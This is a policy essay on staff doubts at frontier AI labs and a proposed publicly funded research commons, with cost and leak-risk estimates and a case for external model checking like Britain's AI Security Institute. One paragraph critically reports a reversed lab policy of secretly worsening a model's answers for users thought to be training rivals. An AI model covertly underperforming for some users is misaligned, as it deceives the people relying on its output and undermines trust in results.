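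In November 2026 Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

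Axios describes a debate, not a joint threat to leave. Moving between the labs may not work as a protest, since the same doubts exist at both. A common demand from staff at both companies would be stronger, because neither lab could refuse it on the grounds that its rival had not agreed. But the staff disagree about what to ask for, and the models in question are secret, so outsiders would struggle to judge whether the demand was reasonable.

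### Spreading talent through public research

A public research body would give these people somewhere else to work. Konwinski proposes a "research commons", funded by public and philanthropic money, where researchers from many institutions could use advanced models and large amounts of compute. The main argument is that people find mistakes by checking one another's work, and too few people outside the labs can now check frontier research.

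Universities can't fill this gap on their present budgets. Their researchers' real pay has fallen since 2001, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of a study by Akcigit and colleagues. In the study, academics who moved to industry earned 63% more than similar people who moved between universities. The summary suggests that public spending on compute and access to data may matter as much as traditional research subsidies.

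Access matters as well as money. Konwinski recounts that Anthropic had a policy under which it could secretly worsen a model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. The company reversed the policy after criticism. Konwinski objects that Anthropic assumed the decision was its own to make. A scientist who depends on a lab's model for an experiment can't be sure of the results if the lab may change the model without saying so.

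Compute would take most of the budget. Anthropic had about 380 H100-equivalents for each employee, so giving 500 public researchers the same amount would take 190,000 chips. Renting them at an assumed $2 per chip-hour would cost about $3.3 billion a year. Paying the researchers $300,000 each would cost $150 million a year. Even if the body needed only half as many chips because it wouldn't serve customers, compute would cost 11 times as much as salaries. Britain's Isambard-AI, one of the largest public AI computers, has about 5,400 chips, less than half of 1% of Anthropic's total at the end of 2025.

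Konwinski concedes that a commons would not match the largest labs' budgets, but thinks scarcity could push researchers towards ideas the labs have overlooked. That is possible but may be wishful, because a new design that works only in very large models would still be beyond the commons' budget, and a lab could copy anything useful the commons published.

There are also reasons not to want more people at the frontier. A public body that trained its own powerful models would add a competitor to the race and a target for spies. Suppose each site has a 5% chance (an invented figure) of a serious leak in a year, independently of the others. Three sites would then have a 14% chance of at least one leak, and 12 sites would have a 46% chance. A commons that published its methods would also give them to people no regulator can see, and the comparison with chips suggests that nobody could take the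 methods back.

The body might not reduce concentration. It could train several hundred people in frontier methods at public expense and then lose the best of them to labs that pay five times as much. It would mostly keep those who care about independence or are already rich. They might be enough to test models, but perhaps not to build them.

These objections apply much more to training frontier models than to checking them. Britain's AI Security Institute already checks them, with senior staff recruited from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Such a body can study a lab's model under supervision without holding a copy, which avoids creating another site to guard. It needs far fewer chips than training does, and it gives researchers who resign from a lab a way to keep using what they know. But it depends on the labs for access, so it would be much more valuable if the law gave it a right of access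 and the right to publish what it finds.
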